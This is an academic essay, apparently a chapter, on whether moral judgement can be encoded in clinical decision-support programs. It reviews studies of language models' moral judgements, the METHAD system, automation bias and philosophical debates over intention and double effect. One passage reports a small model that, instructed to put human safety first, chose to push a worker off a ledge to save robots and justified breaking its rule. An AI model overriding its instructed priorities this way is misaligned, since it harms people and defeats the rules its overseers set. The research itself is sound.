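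Saim and Jiang also used sets of claims about what someone deserves, each with reasonable and unreasonable versions. Adding a negative emotion led Llama-3.1-8B to rate the unreasonable versions above the reasonable ones in 20% of sets, compared with 3–4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Four human annotators who rated 100 of the everyday situations did not show the models' general pattern, though four people are too few to establish how humans respond. Some of the shifts may be reasonable. One of the templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive, and a virtue theorist would want the verdict to depend on whether someone acted out of compassion or anger.

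In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed plausibly relevant details in dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims the agent's family. Across 22 models, most of these changes made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. In a survey of 132 people, the corresponding shifts were 8.3 points for benefits, 10.5 for suffering and 12.2 for family. The shifts were therefore similar in size, but models and people mostly responded to different things, and a model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers when people changed theirs.

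A language model's moral judgements are harder to defend if they change in response to material that has nothing to do with the case. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting short passages, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. In dilemmas with a clearly better answer, unpleasant passages made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters over 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose that answer. Much of that drop may come from the extra text itself, because neutral and pleasant passages also made this model's answers worse. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less, and many of the changes were not statistically significant.

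The larger models did better in both the emotion and the distractor studies, so the most dramatic figures should not be applied to every model. Before using a model, a hospital can test it by taking a case with an agreed answer, adding an angry son or a broken lift to the notes, and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Agreement with doctors

Medical dilemmas are a better test than trolley problems, but they seldom have an agreed answer. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) compared three models' answers to 44 yes-or-no questions about patient autonomy with the majority view of five physicians. They then repeatedly revised their prompts to bring the models' answers closer to the physicians'.

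| Model | Matched the physicians at first | Matched after revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 39 of 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 38 of 44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

The scores in the first column are poor, since tossing a coin would match about 22. The improvement in the second column is less impressive than it looks, because Mugu and colleagues revised the prompts on the same cases they used to measure it. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could go ahead. When the revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini answered no. Whoever revised the question had already noticed that consent was the problem, which is what a doctor would want the program to point out.

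The panel also consisted of physicians, not ethicists. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), which examines how models trade off values such as fairness and patient benefit, lists a comparison with clinical ethicists as future work. METHAD has already been compared with them, despite its limits.

More recent models agree with one another fairly often. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 very short cases. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. The study did not define correct answers, so this shows only that a hospital switching models could expect different advice in about one case in five.

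Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, on 50 cases chosen because reasonable doctors might differ on them. Each case offers two recommendations. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same one. Asked the same question repeatedly, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians. If a hospital used one model for everyone, nearly all patients would get the same advice in a case where their doctors would have split 55 to 45.

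Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model and physician gave to the four principles of medical ethics. Reviewers labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral (0) towards each principle. The method subtracts the second option's label from the first's and finds the weights that best explain the choices:

```
log-odds of choosing option 1 =
    w(autonomy)        × difference in autonomy
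  + w(beneficence)     × difference in beneficence
  + w(non-maleficence) × difference in non-maleficence
  + w(justice)         × difference in justice
```

Most models' weights fell within the range found among the physicians. That is reassuring about their general priorities, but the method cannot detect whether a model distinguishes intended from foreseen harm. It defines non-maleficence as avoiding foreseeable harm, so it could give titrated sedation −1 for a 5% risk of death and the lethal dose the same score for killing the patient to end her pain.

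### The refused caesarean

Meier, one of METHAD's designers, compares METHAD with ChatGPT using a case that other researchers gave the chatbot in 2023, when it ran on GPT-4. In the case, a woman in labour at 36 weeks needs a caesarean because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby, but she insists on a vaginal delivery.

ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles and, in Meier's view, handled beneficence and justice well. But it repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake was ethically equivalent to overriding it for the baby's. Meier argues that preventing harm may outweigh her autonomy only when the baby is at risk, because the baby is a dependent third party who cannot decide. If only her own life is at stake, her refusal should be decisive, as it is when a Jehovah's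 Witness declines a transfusion.

Some people would treat the two situations alike because they consider the woman's refusal decisive in both. In English law, for example, a competent woman may refuse a caesarean even if the baby will die without it. But this reasoning does not justify ChatGPT's answer, which recommended weighing the interests of mother and baby against the other principles instead of treating her refusal as decisive.

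METHAD also got refusals wrong at first, but its error was easier to trace because a person can inspect its weights. ChatGPT gives reasons in words, but Meier points out that these may not be what produced the answer. It also often lists arguments without recommending anything, partly because of its developers' content policies.

The comparison has no common score because one program takes numbers as input and the other takes prose. It also covers only one case and a model from 2023. Meier warns that later models may not share an earlier model's shortcomings, so the error about autonomy is a reason to test current models on refusals, but not evidence that they fail.

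### Whether the model has encoded a theory

Language models can take moral considerations as input, such as a doctor's wish that a patient die, and these often change the output. Their verdicts can also change with how a harm comes about. It is uncertain what they compute between input and output, and their stated reasons are an unreliable guide to it.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5.5 permits pulling the lever and labels its reasoning utilitarian, with the highest confidence. The explanation adds that the worker "is not being used as a means in the same direct way" as in other trolley cases. That point is irrelevant to utilitarianism and comes from the doctrine of double effect. Both theories permit pulling the lever, so the label does no harm in this case, but a doctor who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to permit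 pushing someone off the footbridge to save others.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model called Command-R 7B was instructed to minimise harm to humans first and harm to robots second. In a scenario set in a burning building, the model's answer was to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. Its justification correctly gave minimising harm to humans as the highest priority, but then defended breaking that rule on the grounds that the robots could help in future rescues.

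Singh and colleagues call a model *value-coincident* if its usual answers happen to match a moral framework, and *value-aware* if it can follow the framework even when its usual answers differ. Depending on the model, between 14.0% and 27.4% of combinations of dilemma and priority list produced a choice contrary to the list both with and without instructions. In medical dilemmas, the average was 31.0%. These failures include refusing to kill a healthy patient for organs. A hospital would welcome that refusal, but it would be relying on the model's usual answers to prevent the killing, and the robot case shows that those answers are not always so desirable. Of the three strengths of encoding distinguished earlier, these small models look weakest at applying a stated rule, even though they can represent almost anything and give a verdict on it.

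A defender could reply that people also make moral judgements without a theory. Doctors often recognise a wrong act before they can say why, and some give bad explanations of good decisions. If a model's verdicts are reliably right, it may not matter whether it has a theory. This is a fair point about cases like those used to test the model, but different rules can agree on all of those cases and disagree on a new one. "Avoid violence" and "never use a death as a means" both forbid the transplant, but only the second forbids a lethal injection, which is gentle and uses the patient's death to end her pain.

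Paired cases could show which of these rules a model has learned. One plan might read "raise the dose until she is comfortable" and the other "raise the dose until her breathing stops", with the patient, drug and remaining wording unchanged. If the model rejects only the second, the test should continue with pairs in which the forbidden plan sounds kind and the permitted one, such as a painful amputation that saves a life, sounds brutal. Passing hundreds of these pairs would be good evidence that the model had learned the distinction, whatever moral theory its answers cite.

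Researchers can also look inside a model, which makes its workings less opaque, though still harder to read than METHAD's weights. Raimondi and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer of a fine-tuned model with activity from the version before fine-tuning, and the Knobe effect disappeared. Sauter and Schirmer raised and lowered a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activity. These methods can alter a pattern of judgement without retraining, but neither produces a rule that a hospital committee could read and approve.

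### A model to read the notes and a program to apply the rule

One response is to let each kind of program do what it does best. A language model would read the notes and fill in a form, and a rule-based program such as HERA would apply the conditions of double effect to the entries. For the woman with cancer, the form might record:

- the drug, the starting dose and the point at which the doctor will stop raising it;
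- the patient's request and whether she can make her own decisions;
- the risk of early death and where the figure comes from;
- the stated purpose, with the sentence in the notes that supports it.

The program would then give the same verdict for the same entries, and the doctor could correct a wrong entry before it affected the advice. A mention of an angry relative in the notes could still affect the entries on the form, but not how the program applied the rule.

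How well a language model extracts information depends on what it has to extract. Chandak and colleagues used a second language model to read each free-text answer and record which of the two options it recommended. The model matched a human reviewer on all 50 answers they checked. Moral labels are much less certain. When eight physicians relabelled the same cases, pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time on whether an option promoted, violated or was neutral towards a principle. Doctors filling in a form should therefore be asked for the dose at which they will stop, which somebody can check, rather than whether the plan "violates non-maleficence".

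Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a model fills in each entry correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete a six-entry form without error about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), but would get all twenty of METHAD's inputs right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The doctor would have to review the entries, which reduces the time saved by using the language model. The most difficult entry would still be the causal one. If the notes do not make clear whether the lethal drug relieves pain directly or only by killing the patient, the language model's entry will be a guess, which the rule-based program will treat as a fact.

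Meier proposes a different combination, in which a tool gives a precise numerical verdict and a verbal justification for it. METHAD could supply the number and a language model could write the justification. The justification would have to be based on METHAD's own weights and inputs, for example "the patient's refusal lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.2", because a language model given only the final number could defend 0.2 as persuasively as 0.8.

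## The view that moral judgement should not be encoded

Some critics think a program should not make moral judgements at all, however good the model or the form it uses. They give four main arguments: rules cannot capture moral knowledge, nobody can check a program's moral answers against the truth, a decision is legitimate only if the people it affects could accept it, and doctors who rely on such a program will change for the worse. A hospital that rejects the first argument could still worry that its doctors will stop thinking for themselves.

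### Features that change sides

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that nobody can write down a moral outlook as a set of rules. However carefully someone drafts the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to the person who drafted them. Kindness, for example, often means sparing people's feelings, but sometimes another person's rights matter more. A son may be upset if a doctor tells his mother that she is dying, but if she asks, she is entitled to know. A kind doctor has to recognise this, so a rule for kindness would also have to cover fairness, and eventually every other virtue.

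The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends *particularism*, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on principles. His main premise is that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls the holism of reasons. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against the law. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

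In the sedation case, a patient's request for deeper sedation normally counts in favour of it. If her son has pressured her into asking, the same request may be a reason to wait and talk to her alone. Simple addition cannot represent this, but a single extra term solves the problem:

```
score for deeper sedation = 2 × request - 3 × request × pressure
```

If "request" and "pressure" are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, a free request adds 2 points and a pressured one subtracts 1. These weights are invented, but a program could learn similar ones from examples, and a language model can learn far more complicated interactions. Dancy himself has suggested that neural networks may help explain how people classify situations without principles. Holism is therefore a good argument against simple addition but not against learned weights.

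McDowell's claim is harder to answer, because a trained network is still a finite formula, even with billions of terms. He draws on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which someone learns to add 2, continues correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004 and 1008. Everything the person wrote up to 1000 fits both the right rule and a different one. The same is true of the answers of a program that has matched its designers on every training case.

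But Wittgenstein's example is about a person, so it gives no reason to trust doctors more than programs. A defender of McDowell could answer that people who learned a practice from one another usually continue it in the same way, and that colleagues notice when someone does not. Hospitals have less experience of how programs handle new cases. That is a reason to test programs on unfamiliar cases, but it does not prove that they must fail.

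People who believe in moral principles often reply to Dancy by adding exceptions. For example, a promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force. Dancy objects that the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep a promise, only a condition that enables the promise to be a reason. The philosopher Brad Hooker doubts that this distinction is necessary and denies that it would establish particularism anyway. In a program, the distinction affects the explanation more than the verdict. The explanation should include the patient's request as a reason for sedation and note that nobody appears to have pressured her, without listing the lack of pressure as a second reason.

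McDowell also thinks that some considerations *silence* others instead of outweighing them. When a situation calls for courage, a courageous person may see the danger as no reason at all to run away. A competent adult's refusal of treatment arguably silences the medical benefit in the same way, and a program can have a rule for that case. But if McDowell is right, nobody can write a complete list of such cases.

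McDowell's argument counts against programs whose verdicts nobody reviews, but much less against warnings. He accepts Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold for the most part, and a warning that is usually right can be very useful to a doctor who is free to dismiss it. Dancy also accepts that people can learn from earlier cases, as long as they ask whether a feature matters in the new case instead of assuming that it must. A program could follow this advice by showing the doctor two similar patients and pointing out how they differ from the current one.

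### No answer key

Doctors can use later biopsies to check a program that finds tumours on scans, but no later test shows whether it was right to sedate a patient. Researchers therefore compare a program's moral judgements with those of a panel of people. METHAD's 75% agreement with human answers on unseen cases doesn't show how often its answers were morally right.

Suppose the ethicists were right in 80% of cases, a figure that nobody could know. A program that agreed with them on 75% of yes-or-no questions could be right in anything from 55% to 95% of cases. It would be right in 55% if it disagreed with them only where they were right, and in 95% if it disagreed wherever they were wrong and in another 5% of cases where they were right.

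Panels also change their minds. Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and within twenty years nearly all preferred to tell them. A program that perfectly matched the earlier doctors' views would have advised them not to tell patients.

Ethicists working at the same time sometimes disagree a great deal. In the early 1990s, researchers surveyed people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, most of whom sat on ethics committees. They presented seven versions of a case about a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who is awake at times but shows no awareness. Respondents generally agreed only on the version in which the patient's advance directive and family both favoured stopping life-prolonging treatment, where 93% recommended stopping all of it. Answers to the other six varied considerably and depended partly on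 whether respondents would want such treatment themselves. No respondent followed the patient's directive in every version.

That survey is old and covers only one condition. More recently, Pierson and colleagues surveyed 824 American bioethicists. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, reports that they were more divided on issues such as medical aid in dying than on some others. Schonfeld (2024), the president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, notes in the editorial *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* that the survey also found high levels of agreement. Respondents' general moral commitments also fitted their views on particular issues. A designer who chooses a panel of ethicists may therefore be choosing a moral theory without realising it.

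Clinical ethicists seem to agree most when the patient's wishes are clear. The journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports that they consider a capable patient's right to refuse burdensome life-sustaining treatment established, but that they can reasonably disagree in most cases. Her example of disagreement is a method of organ donation in which surgeons restart blood flow in the donor's body after the donor is declared dead. Prominent scholars and institutions support each side.

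Moral questions may still have right answers, since people disagree about many questions that do. But the disagreement makes a panel's majority a poor standard for judging a program's answers, especially if the researchers don't publish how the panel split. A program could give a verdict only where ethicists largely agree and otherwise show the doctor that they are divided. It would have given a verdict on one of the seven versions of the vegetative-state case.

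The same difficulty affects human advisers. In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making* (2023), Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute how to measure the quality of hospital ethics services. Until they settle this, nobody can establish whether a program gives better or worse ethical support than the service it would supplement.

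### Decisions that those affected could accept

Discourse ethics, which the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed, gives experts' answers no special authority. On this view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it in a free discussion among equals. Everyone with a stake may take part, question any claim and express their own needs, and nobody may use pressure to stop them. Habermas adds that everyone concerned must be able to accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of people generally following the norm. This test covers foreseeable consequences but does not separately mention an agent's intentions.

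Lozano proposes basing clinical decision support on discourse ethics. Patients, clinicians and others whom a program affects would help plan and develop it, instead of leaving the moral questions to technical experts. Following Adela Cortina's approach, they would begin with the purpose of the practice, study the setting in detail, and then work out which values and principles apply there. A hospital discussing sedation might begin with the relief of suffering, find out which staff can give sedation at night, and agree on what to offer when none of them is available.

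Lozano wants programs to support a dialogue instead of giving verdicts. Such a program would supply morally relevant information, set out the arguments for a suggestion, and let users trace and challenge each step. For the woman with cancer, it might show that she has asked for relief but that nobody has recorded whether she would accept being unconscious. It might also prompt users to check who else could give the sedation. An expected-utility program takes the list of options as given, so on the shift where nobody can sedate, it compares only the lethal dose with present care. A nurse in the discussion might know that a colleague on another ward can titrate midazolam, so the doctor would not have to choose between those two options.

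This is an attractive feature, but Habermas's theory suits hospital policy much better than urgent decisions about a patient. A dying patient cannot wait for everyone to agree, a patient in severe pain cannot debate with a doctor on equal terms, and an unconscious patient cannot debate at all. Habermas's principle allows for this by asking what people *could* accept, but then somebody has to judge what an absent or unconscious person would have said, which is the kind of moral judgement the discussion was supposed to replace.

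It is also unclear how much weight relatives should have. The son may be deeply affected if his mother refuses treatment, but few people would let him overrule her. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Mussie, 2026) describes earlier research in Ethiopia in which older patients and health professionals reported that a family's involvement could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the practitioner's recommendation. A discussion there might produce a different policy from one in Germany. A supporter of discourse ethics could accept this difference as sensitivity to context, or insist that no free discussion would allow relatives to override a competent patient. The second answer protects the patient, but it relies on a principle that people could have written into the program from the start.

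Lozano's proposal also keeps more expert judgement than its theory suggests. In one part, experts score the agent, deed and consequences in many scenarios, meet to discuss them, and then use the scores to train the program. Patients do not take part in that step. Lozano even suggests that self-driving cars could use such a system to make life-and-death decisions in accidents, which is hard to reconcile with a program that only supports human dialogue. The proposal describes no working system, so nobody can yet say whether a program built this way would improve discussions on a ward.

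### Deference, skill and responsibility

A program can affect moral decisions even when a doctor makes the final choice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that an automated system's judgement is better than a person's and accept it by default. The review by Poszler and Lange, which Lozano summarises, lists this bias as a major risk of decision-support systems, along with the loss of moral skill and gaps in responsibility.

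There is some experimental evidence that people defer to software on moral questions. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave American participants advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice shifted their judgements whether it was for or against the sacrifice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. The participants were members of the public answering a single trolley problem, and doctors with a real patient might be harder to sway. But the result suggests that asking doctors whether a program influenced them is an unreliable way to find out.

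The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy rather than moral judgement. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth about 28% of the time before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Whether moral judgement fades in a similar way is uncertain, partly because it has no measure of error equivalent to a missed growth.

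Mussie argues that a hospital can preserve human oversight formally while weakening it in practice. Doctors can still reject a recommendation, but they may defer to it because it looks objective or has the institution's backing, even when they have good reasons to question it. The argument is conceptual, but ordinary hospital rules could easily produce this result. *Ethics consultations* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code, treats ethics consultants as advisers and says that doctors should explain their reasoning when they don't follow the advice. That seems sensible for occasional consultations. But if a hospital applied the same rule to a program that gave advice on every patient, disagreeing would take more work than agreeing, because only disagreement would require a written explanation. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove this difference.

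Responsibility becomes harder to assign because several people contribute to the recommendation. If a doctor gives the lethal dose on a program's advice, the doctor can blame the program, the programmer can blame the value of 40 that a committee gave to an early death, and the committee can reply that the doctor made the decision. Lozano holds that only the health professionals can be truly accountable, because an AI system is not a moral agent, but accepts that they are less responsible if they cannot trace or understand the output. It would be fairer to hold the committee responsible for the values it approved and the doctor for using them on this patient, but this requires a program whose values both can inspect.

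### What researchers and doctors have said

Benzinger and colleagues searched four databases in September 2022 for the reasons people give for and against these programs, and analysed 24 articles and 20 commentaries. Only one article reported empirical research, and all but two of the 44 publications had first authors in the United States or Europe. The publications discussed five tools, of which only METHAD existed, as a proof of concept. Most of the reasons concerned METHAD or the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed program that would estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

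Patient autonomy came up far more often than any other principle. Supporters hoped that better predictions would help more incapacitated patients get the treatment they would have chosen and ease some of the burden on their relatives. Critics replied that statistics about similar people might displace the individual's own wishes, and that programs could reproduce existing biases or favour the hospital's budget. Some expected doctors to lose ethical sensitivity if they no longer worked through hard cases.

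The review found almost nothing about how people interact with the programs, although that topic is central to research on other clinical decision support, and little about whether users could understand the programs' outputs. The reasons are therefore mostly scholars' hopes and fears from before anyone had used such a tool on a ward. How often a reason appears does not show how good it is.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany. The survey described a future program that predicts what an incapacitated patient would want when there is no valid advance directive and the patient's preferences are largely unknown. The doctors were sceptical but did not reject the idea outright. Of the 400 doctors, 394 answered at least one open question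 about the program's opportunities and risks.

| Opportunity | Doctors who mentioned it | Risk | Doctors who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Dehumanised decisions | 146 |
| More objectivity, less bias | 88 | Too much reliance on the program | 55 |
| Better procedures | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

Three doctors saw no new risks, and 21 saw no new opportunities. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace how the program reached its result. Those who cared more about this tended to be less willing to accept the program, but the correlation was weak (−0.14). One doctor wrote that patients sometimes have a right to irrational decisions, which an objective program could overlook. Another worried about disabled patients, because healthy people often underestimate how good life with a disability can be.

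The doctors viewed human ethics services more favourably. About 82% had access to one, and 59% of those had used it. Among doctors without access, 92% wanted it. Benzinger and colleagues suspect that people comfortable with technology were overrepresented, because the sample came from an online panel. If so, German doctors in general may be even more sceptical of decision-support software. But the survey was about predicting a patient's wishes, which is a factual question even if the answer has moral importance. Doctors might well have objected more to a program that determined what they were permitted to do.

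### Slow committees and programs that ask questions

Defenders of these programs can reply that the critics compare them with an ideal committee. A national survey of American hospitals in 1999–2000 found that the median general hospital had held only three ethics consultations in the previous year. Most of the people giving the advice were also clinicians at the hospital, who may find it awkward to challenge a colleague. In the German survey, nearly one doctor in five had no access to an ethics service, and some hoped that a program would help when there was no time to consult anyone. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that AI could help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement. They propose a method that combines explicit principles with learning from people's judgements, using kidney allocation as a test case.

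The vegetative-state survey supports both the critics' argument and this reply. If a recommendation depends partly on what the consultant would want for herself, two patients with the same condition and the same wishes could receive different advice. A program with fixed rules would treat them alike. But consistency is worth less if the rules are wrong, because the program would repeat the same mistake in every hospital that used it, while committees that reach different conclusions would not all make the same one.

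A program can also help people deliberate without giving a verdict. For a plan to sedate, it could work in this order:

1. The doctor records the plan and the reasons for it before seeing any output.
2. The program lists missing facts, such as the point at which the doctor will stop raising the dose.
3. It shows the best arguments for and against each option, with the source of each, and one or two similar cases.
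4. The doctor discusses the options with the patient, or with whoever speaks for her, and records the decision and the reason.

This procedure would leave the doctor to judge whether a feature counts for or against the plan, and would need no answer key. Recording a view first should also make it easier to notice when the program has changed that view. The program could still give a firm warning when a plan conflicts with a well-established rule, such as that a competent adult may refuse treatment.

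The choice of questions would influence doctors. A program that always asked about the risk of early death and never about pain would push them towards undertreating pain, even if it never recommended anything. But a doctor can notice and ignore a bad question more easily than a bad weight among thousands. A hospital could also test whether the questions help by counting how often they lead a doctor to correct a fact, ask the patient what she wants or find an option not on the list.

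## Does intention decide what may be done, or only how a person is judged?

A program that records a doctor's plan to sedate a patient could also record the doctor's reason. Whether that reason should affect the program's advice depends on a long-running dispute in moral philosophy. A program that recommends treatments needs to include the doctor's intention if a bad intention can make an otherwise acceptable treatment impermissible, but not if intention affects only how much blame the doctor deserves. A program that reviews past conduct needs to include it on either view, because the review may have to cover whether a doctor who gave an acceptable treatment for a terrible reason should go on treating patients.

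Philosophical opinion has moved towards the view that intention affects only how a person is judged. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, says this change took place over the previous forty years and thinks the doctrine of double effect has probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. He himself defends the older view that intention can affect what may be done.

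### Thomson's hospital official

Judith Jarvis Thomson was one of the main critics of that older view. In a passage that Holton quotes, a doctor asks the responsible hospital official whether she may inject a dying patient with the fatal dose of morphine he has requested. The official says that the answer depends on what she would intend, and that she may not give the injection if she would be doing so to cause death. Thomson finds this absurd. The doctor is asking about the injection, so she should consider the patient's pain, his wishes and the other treatments available, none of which she can learn about by examining her own motives.

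Thomson accepts that a doctor who relishes killing a patient has a serious moral fault, but she denies that the patient should therefore have to wait for a doctor with better intentions. Defenders of an outcome-only program say the same about sedation.

In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his dying wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her. McMahan answers that "may" has several senses, since an act can be permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believes. A loving husband who reasonably believed the cure was poison would raise the same puzzle, so the example seems to be about false beliefs more than bad intentions. The doctor who hopes for the 5% is a better test, because he or she has no false beliefs about the drug.

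### Deliberating and criticising

Anyone who holds that intention is irrelevant to permissibility has to explain why it so often seems relevant. T. M. Scanlon attempts this in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), a pair of papers by him and Dancy. Suppose a hospital doctor has enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need less. The doctor is permitted to save the five. Now suppose the five need organs instead, and the doctor withholds the drug from the one patient so that he will die and his organs can be used. Everyone Scanlon asked thought this was wrong, although the doctor does the same thing to the one patient in both cases by leaving him untreated. The obvious explanation is that the doctor intends the patient's death only in the second case.

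Scanlon has a different explanation. A hospital's duty to treat its patients has exceptions, which include other patients' need for the same drug but not their need for this patient's organs. The second doctor therefore has no justification for withholding the drug, whatever the doctor intends.

People confuse the two explanations, he argues, because they use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise what someone has done. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. A critic can say afterwards that he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he should keep his word, the answer would have been that he had promised, not that he would be aiming at a profit if he broke it.

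This account is easier to encode than the doctor's intention. The designer specifies which facts can count in favour of each option, and the program uses only those. A program that allocates a scarce drug would count other patients' need for it but not the value of anyone's organs, and it would give every doctor the same advice. Scanlon would expect trouble with the designer's list, because he thinks it is often impossible to state a principle so fully that people can apply it without judgement.

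The designer would also still have to decide whether ending the patient's pain counts in favour of injecting a lethal dose, which ends the pain by killing her. Thomson would say it does if the patient wanted the drug, but the woman in the sedation case asked for relief, not death. A designer who leaves out intention has to ask what can justify killing a patient instead of what the doctor is aiming at, and opponents of euthanasia can still answer that killing a patient is never justified.

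Scanlon allows intentions to matter in one way. A man who tells a friend his troubles has a complaint if the friend is secretly planning to put them in a comic novel, because he would not have spoken had he known. Similarly, patients let hospital staff do things to their bodies on the understanding that the staff are trying to help. Scanlon thinks this understanding can probably be stated without mentioning intentions, as a list of what staff will do. That seems right for most patients, who care mainly about being treated properly. But a woman who learned that her doctor hoped she would die might well refuse to let that doctor sedate her, and she would be entitled to refuse.

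### Intention as part of the act

Defenders of the older view reply that Thomson's official does not yet know what the doctor proposes to do. Finnis (1998), in *Euthanasia, Morality, and Law*, distinguishes giving painkillers to kill from giving them to suppress pain. On this view, the two are different acts even if the dose is the same. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Principle of Double Effect* builds this into its first condition, which requires that the immediate act, "informed by our immediate intention", be good.

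Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, sets out the moral theory behind this position, which Finnis developed with Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle. It absolutely forbids people to damage basic human goods such as life and health intentionally, even with the victim's consent. She gives three reasons for applying the ban only to what people intend:

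- Choosing something shapes a person's character in a way that merely accepting it does not. Someone who chooses to kill becomes a killer, even if he regrets it.
- People fully control what they choose, but not what follows from it.
- Every choice neglects some good, so nobody could obey an absolute ban on harmful side effects.

The third reason is the best, but it matters only to people who believe in absolute bans. The first could equally well support the other side, since Thomson thinks a fact about the doctor's character should affect our opinion of the doctor, not whether the treatment is permissible. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) closes this gap by assuming that an act's permissibility depends at least partly on how it forms the agent's character.

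Moschella also offers a pair of cases in which a bystander can divert a trolley from five people to one, a politician with harmful policies. In the first, the bystander wants only to save the five. In the second, the bystander also wants the politician dead to end the policies. Moschella thinks diverting the trolley is clearly wrong in the second case. Her critics will ask whether the five should die because the bystander cannot stop wanting the politician dead.

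Other defenders claim less. Ralph Wedgwood holds that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if its bad effect is intended, so other reasons can still outweigh it. Victor Tadros argues that victims have a special complaint when somebody harms them to use them for a goal. A program that weighs reasons could accommodate either view, provided the doctor's intention could be determined.

McMahan also argues more directly against one of the critics, Frances Kamm. She says that people killed by a terror bomber cannot object to his intention if another pilot could permissibly have killed them in the same raid while attacking a military target. McMahan replies that this reasoning would also abolish the difference between killing and letting die, which Kamm and Thomson both accept. Suppose an enemy is about to murder a man, and you could prevent it only by breaking several of your own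 bones. You may let him die, but you may not shoot him first to keep his organs usable for transplants. He would die at the same moment either way, so facts about the agent must sometimes affect what is permissible.

This is a good reply to Kamm, but it does not show that intention is one of those facts. The two are very different for a program, because a chart can show whether a doctor gave or withheld a drug, but it does not show what the doctor hoped would happen.

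### What an adviser should do about a bad intention

McMahan also considers a commander who has to choose a pilot for a justified raid on a military target next to a children's hospital. One pilot has acceptable intentions but would probably be shot down or miss. The other would hit the target precisely, but only because he wants to destroy the hospital and spread terror. McMahan believes the second pilot would act impermissibly, but the commander may still send him. People are responsible mainly for their own intentions and have little reason to prevent an act that is wrong only because of someone else's intentions.

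A decision-support system is in the commander's position. If the only doctor who can titrate a sedative also wants the patient dead, Thomson would say that the doctor may sedate the patient. McMahan would say that the doctor acts wrongly if that wish is the reason for the sedation, but his argument about the commander implies that a hospital may still arrange it. Both views let the program recommend sedation, so the disagreement matters less for recommendations than it first appears, at least when the treatment itself is acceptable.

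The comparison assumes that the doctor will give exactly the treatment the program recommends. The commander knows where the bombs will fall, whereas a doctor who wants a patient dead may not stop the infusion once the patient is comfortable. A hospital that knew of the doctor's wish should have somebody else watch the infusion.

### Wrongness and blame in Cushman's experiments

In 2008 the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested how ordinary people use mental states and outcomes in different kinds of moral judgement. His stories independently varied whether the agent wanted to cause harm, whether the agent believed the act would cause it, and whether the harm occurred. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks welding will burn it, and whether it does. Some participants rated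 how wrong or permissible her behaviour was, and others rated how much blame or punishment she deserved.

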